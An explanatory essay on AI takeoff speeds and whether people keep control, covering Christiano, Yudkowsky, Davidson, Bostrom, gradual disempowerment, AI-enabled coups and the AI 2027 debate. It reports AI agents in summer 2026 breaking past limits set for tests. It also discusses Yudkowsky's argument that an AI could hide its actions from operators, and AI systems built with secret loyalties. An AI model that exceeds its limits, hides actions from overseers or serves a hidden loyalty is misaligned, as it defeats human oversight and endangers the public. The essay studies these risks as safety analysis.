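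Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI would be easier to build and almost as useful, so somebody would build and sell it first. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

In a published chat, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagree about nearly every step of this argument. Yudkowsky expects world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI kills everybody within seconds. In that case, output would never double over four years, and Christiano's test would detect a fast takeoff only when nobody was left to respond. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo also objects to the measure, because he thinks people could lose their last chance to prevent a disaster well before growth speeds up.

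Yudkowsky also denies that a slightly worse AI would have a slightly smaller effect. His analogy is a nuclear reactor, where the outcome depends on how large each generation of neutrons is relative to the last. If a reactor starts with a million neutrons and each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, about 45 neutrons remain after 10,000 generations. In an almost identical reactor where each generation is 1.001 times the size of the last, there are about 22 billion.

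But people can see a threshold coming. Enrico Fermi's team used measurements to track its approach to the threshold before it started the first reactor in 1942. The team then took the reactor just past that point, and the reactor's power doubled about every two minutes until they shut it down. Cunningham and colleagues attempt the same kind of measurement when they estimate whether AI can sustain its own acceleration, but their inputs are much less certain than Fermi's.

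A third measure counts tasks. Tom Davidson, who models how AI could affect economic growth, measures the time from when AI could do 20% of the world's cognitive work to when it could do all of it. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he gives a 50% chance that this takes less than three years, assuming such AI arrives by 2100. If he counts only tasks in AI research, the chance falls to about 30%. His forecast is the same in both cases, but the second period starts earlier because he thinks AI will be able to do 20% of AI research before it can do 20% of all cognitive work.

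### The same change at different intervals

How abrupt a change seems also depends on how often people look at it. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI capability doubles every four months. Researchers dispute how fast AI's abilities are doubling and whether a single number can measure them.

| How often someone looks | Size of each step they see |
|---|---|
| Every month | 1.19 times |
| Every three months | 1.7 times |
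| Every year | 8 times |
| Every two years | 64 times |
| Every four years | 4,096 times |

If a technology's capability doubles every four months, an engineer who tests it every month sees a smooth curve. The Texas legislature normally meets every other year, so its members would face a technology 64 times as capable at each session as at the one before. An agency that needs eighteen months to write a rule would see 23-fold steps. Each step equals 2 to the power of (interval ÷ doubling time), so for each step to be no more than a doubling, either the agency would have to finish its rules in four months or the capability would have to take eighteen months to double.

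Whether change looks gradual also depends on what people measure. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI improves steadily while remaining a tiny part of the economy. Output hardly changes until AI is about to overtake everything else, so the takeoff is slow when measured by technology but fast when measured by GDP.

A reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* defends Christiano's test with a simple model. Suppose AI can replace people at everything, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Call human output 1, and let AI output triple every year. In the year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, the total doubles from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from 1/81 to 1, so the total rose from 1.01 to 2. With a little growth in human output, the total would have more than doubled over those four years, so the takeoff just qualifies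 as slow.

The result changes if AI output grows tenfold a year. Total output then doubles within a single year for the first time when AI output rises from 0.125 to 1.25, which takes the total from 1.125 to 2.25. Over the previous four years, the total had grown by only about 12%, ignoring growth in human output. People who watched only the economy would call this takeoff abrupt, although AI output grew at the same rate throughout.

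Davidson expects AI to go from doing 20% of human jobs to all of them in about three years, and to become far better than people within another year. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which nobody would want to ski down even though no point on it is much higher than the point a millimetre away.

### When institutions can't speed up

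MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. In this version, the first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and John F. Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if he and the president's other advisers had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a much riskier course.

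MacAskill and Moorhouse worry because people would still think, learn and negotiate at much the same speed as before. It would be as if technology kept its old pace but people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Institutions also have fixed schedules. In 2020 the FDA had to give 15 days' public notice before its advisers could meet about America's first COVID vaccine, and they met almost a month after its maker had announced the trial results. A 15-day notice hardly matters for a vaccine that takes ten years to develop, but it would be a sixth of the time if development took 90 days.

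MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that people have to prepare some decisions before the acceleration starts. They grant that AI advisers could help with many later problems, but some problems will arrive before anyone has an adviser they can trust, and others will be much harder to solve later. An agreement to share power, for example, is easier to reach while nobody knows who will end up with it. They also suggest spreading data centres across democratic countries and removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use AI.

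People can spend years preparing for the wrong event, so preparation has the same weakness that Collingridge saw in forecasting. Decisions about who may act and who can stop them depend less on accurate forecasts than rules for a particular weapon or product do. MacAskill and Moorhouse's ten-year estimate could also be far too short, since they acknowledge that progress would be slower where experiments are slow or expensive. Better institutions would still be useful if progress took longer.

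### Gradual change that people control

Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change to leave people in control, because people can change the outcome at every stage between a new AI model and its effects on society. In their guide on AI as Normal Technology, they call these opportunities "points of leverage". A hospital, for example, can refuse to buy a diagnostic program, a regulator can limit what it may be used for, and a doctor can overrule it.

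They don't claim that people can foresee what AI will do to society. Most observers did not expect chatbots to reinforce some users' delusions, and the AI election manipulation that many people predicted has not happened on the expected scale. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast for 2026 was eerily accurate about the technology, they write, but mostly wrong about its social effects. They therefore recommend *resilience*, the ability to respond quickly to harm that nobody predicted. This works only if people survive the first harm and can undo most of it.

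Narayanan and Kapoor's case on safety is separate from their case on slow diffusion. Developers *align* an AI system when they train it to share their goals, and *control* it when they limit what it can do regardless of its goals. A company can control an AI agent by giving it only the files it needs, recording its actions and having an employee approve every payment. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI systems without aligning them, and that doing so doesn't seem particularly hard.

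The break-ins of summer 2026 count against the last part. OpenAI and Anthropic have more expertise than almost anyone, and their agents still got past limits the companies had set for tests. The companies discovered and contained the break-ins, and some of the tests had been badly configured. That fits the claim that control requires no scientific breakthrough, but it doesn't suggest that control is easy.

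Control also depends on the system not persuading people to give it up. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Giving to charity is not clearly against the giver's interests, so this doesn't refute the prediction, but it does make a human approver look like a less reliable safeguard.

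### Gradual change that people lose control of

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without any sudden event, and without any AI system trying to take it. It would happen roughly like this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs and ideas need people to make them and pass them on.
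2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people at one task after another. A firm or government that keeps using people falls behind others that don't.
3. As people contribute less, their wages become a smaller share of all income. Firms earn more by serving other buyers, and governments can live on taxes from AI companies, much as some governments live on oil.
4. People's votes, strikes and boycotts lose force, because nobody depends on them as much.
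5. The losses reinforce one another. Companies with more money have more influence over laws, and laws and media shaped by those companies make it harder for people to object.

Suppose workers earn 60 of an economy's annual income of 100. AI then raises total income to 1,000 and wages to 120. Workers are twice as rich, but their share of income has fallen from 60% to 12%, so much more of what the economy produces is for other people. Most workers would probably welcome each year of this change.

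People could keep their influence by owning shares in the AI companies, directly or through their governments. *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* describes a similar scenario, in which AI systems are more or less under control at first, they respect something like property rights, and the Earth is a protected zone. The writer's moderately confident guess is that ordinary humans would still die out within a few decades, because the AI systems would trade with one another in ways that people are too slow to take part in.

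Oil states are the best evidence for the third step, but they also show that it isn't inevitable. Many governments that rely on oil revenue largely ignore their citizens. Norway has been a major oil exporter for decades and is still a democracy, probably because it already had strong courts, unions and a strong parliament when companies found oil there in 1969. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, fight and pay taxes, so it has faced only part of what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

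### Abrupt change that nobody controls

Bostrom's argument that a takeoff could be fast starts from a formula:

speed of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard that is to do. At first people supply most of the effort. After a point that Bostrom calls the *crossover*, the system supplies most of it.

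Suppose the effort after the crossover is proportional to the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, stays the same, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling takes less time than the one before. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel, and the system improves by the same amount every year. An explosion therefore requires recalcitrance to rise more slowly than intelligence.

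Bostrom thinks a new system of human ability could be easy to improve because it could read the whole internet or run on much more hardware. In *Superintelligence 6*, commenters object that developers would have used both before building such a system. This objection has held up well, since developers have long trained models on much of the internet with as many chips as they could get. Bostrom's other reason, that the system does its own research, doesn't depend on unused resources.

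A project that reached superintelligence within days could overpower everyone else before they reacted. Yudkowsky argues that people might also get no warning, because a small improvement could make an AI dangerous without changing the behaviour its operators see. An AI that could hide 95% of its actions from them would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect them to notice, while one that could hide everything would act against them undetected.

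This assumes an AI that has goals to hide and judges its own abilities accurately. The AIs of summer 2026 did not hide their break-ins well enough to escape notice, so clumsy systems do give warnings. Yudkowsky expects people to misread these warnings. He writes that an AI that learns to avoid what its operators call bad will look well-behaved to them. Even if the operators realise the danger and stop, he expects somebody else to continue.

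### Abrupt change that a few people control

An abrupt change can also leave control with whoever directs the AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in a democracy.

People who want to take over a country have always needed help from many others, some of whom refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI systems that could replace soldiers, police and officials would remove this protection if they obeyed whoever gave the orders.

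Davidson and colleagues worry about three conditions in particular. AI systems might be openly loyal to one leader, as an army of robots might be to a president. They might have secret loyalties that their developer built in and buyers can't detect. Or a small group might have exclusive access to the best systems for planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Faster progress makes exclusive access more dangerous. If capability doubles every year, a company with a six-month lead has systems 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival's. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes them 64 times as capable. A gradual takeoff would therefore leave rivals and governments with systems good enough to resist the leader.

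The remedies also depend on acting early. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders inspect systems for hidden loyalties, and share powerful abilities among several groups. Sharing these abilities could make other harms more likely, because more people could misuse them. A government could reduce this risk by sharing them with its courts, its legislature and an opposition party's security experts rather than with everyone.

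### What Narayanan and Kapoor dispute with the AI 2027 authors

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, replied for the AI Futures Project that AI would begin to improve itself within two to ten years and would eventually be able to do what Narayanan and Kapoor thought it couldn't. They answered in their guide that he had mostly talked past them, because his argument depends on whether AI can improve itself and theirs does not.

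In November 2025 they and three of the scenario's authors, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, published a joint statement in Asterisk with the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists eleven points of agreement. It defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt and work with others at least as well as the best humans, and do nearly everything people can do, faster and at lower cost. All the co-authors think AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI is developed, and that it would stop being one if people built and used strong AGI within the next decade.

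They also agree on a good deal of policy. Alignment is unsolved, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep it from running critical systems such as nuclear weapons. Developers should disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits. Governments should watch for rapid, secret AI progress, which they all consider dangerous.

Two disagreements remain, over how fast AI can improve and when strong AGI will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because a system has to learn from use in the real world, which limits how fast it can improve. AI 2027 predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. When the statement came out, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor expect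 people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI by means other than alignment. AI 2027 agrees about weaker systems but predicts that these other controls will fail as AI becomes more superhuman. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether gradual change keeps people in control than about whether change will stay gradual, and whether today's controls would still work if it didn't.

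At a workshop in July 2025, some of them spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none. For example, the statement forecast that AI might reach the top scores on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. One of the tests they named was ARC-AGI, including its third version, which measures how well a system learns unfamiliar games. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that the model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% with features that OpenAI had designed. Both sides expected scores like these, so the results don't favor either view.

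Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI 2027 team also shared a forecast that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts may already be evidence against it, if mathematics counts as science and the proofs are correct. That would fit the AI 2027 team's expectations better, though Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that mathematicians rarely have to wait for results from the outside world.

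### From slow absorption to control

Some people expect slow absorption of a technology to protect them. They reason that it makes change gradual, that gradual change gives them time to respond, and that with enough time they will stay in control. Any one of these steps can fail even if the others hold.

Yudkowsky accepts much of the absorption argument but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks regulation and habit will keep AI from doubling the economy in four years. Flawless translation software, for example, would not remove the legal barriers to trade and migration. He concludes that slow absorption will hide the danger, because people will see little change until an AI is capable enough to act without anyone's permission, and then everything will change at once.

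Christiano answers that there will be AI of intermediate ability, which people can deploy faster than today's AI but not instantly. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that obstacles outside the system would remain. Their reply is convincing for effects that need many people to cooperate, such as rebuilding an industry, but much less so for cyberattacks.

People may not notice how much gradual changes add up to. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* suggests that people would probably halt a project that clearly risked a sudden catastrophe, but would approve a long series of small steps without evaluating each one carefully. Suppose a developer releases any model that is at most 10% riskier than the previous one. After 25 releases, the risk could be almost 11 times as high, although no single decision looked reckless. The developer can avoid this by comparing every model with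 a fixed limit instead of with the last model.

The same writer gives the usual case for gradual change, that people can experiment on weaker systems before stronger ones become dangerous. How much this helps depends on whether a system twice as able as a person fails in the same ways as one far beyond people. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during a takeoff is worth more than time before it, which is close to Amodei's reason for slowing down late. Both points are reasonable if somebody uses the time. Yudkowsky thinks the pandemic shows that people often won't. COVID came in fairly predictable waves, but regulators kept to their usual slow pace, and rich countries did not hurry to build more vaccine factories once they had enough doses for themselves. He leaves out that American regulators authorised a vaccine within a year of learning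 what the virus was, when earlier vaccines had usually taken many years. Institutions can hurry for a few months in an emergency that everyone recognises, but it is less clear that they can do so for years, or for a danger that experts still dispute.

Having more time may also not be enough to keep people in control. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people have decades to respond but grow less able to make anyone listen. By the time there is clear evidence that workers have lost influence, they may have too little left to regain it. The best reply is that people can see this coming and protect their position while others still depend on them. Voters could, for example, require governments to put part of AI companies' profits into a fund that pays every citizen, as Alaska has done with oil money since 1982. The fund would preserve people's spending power after wages fell, but not their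 ability to strike or refuse to fight, and a government that no longer needed their votes could abolish it.
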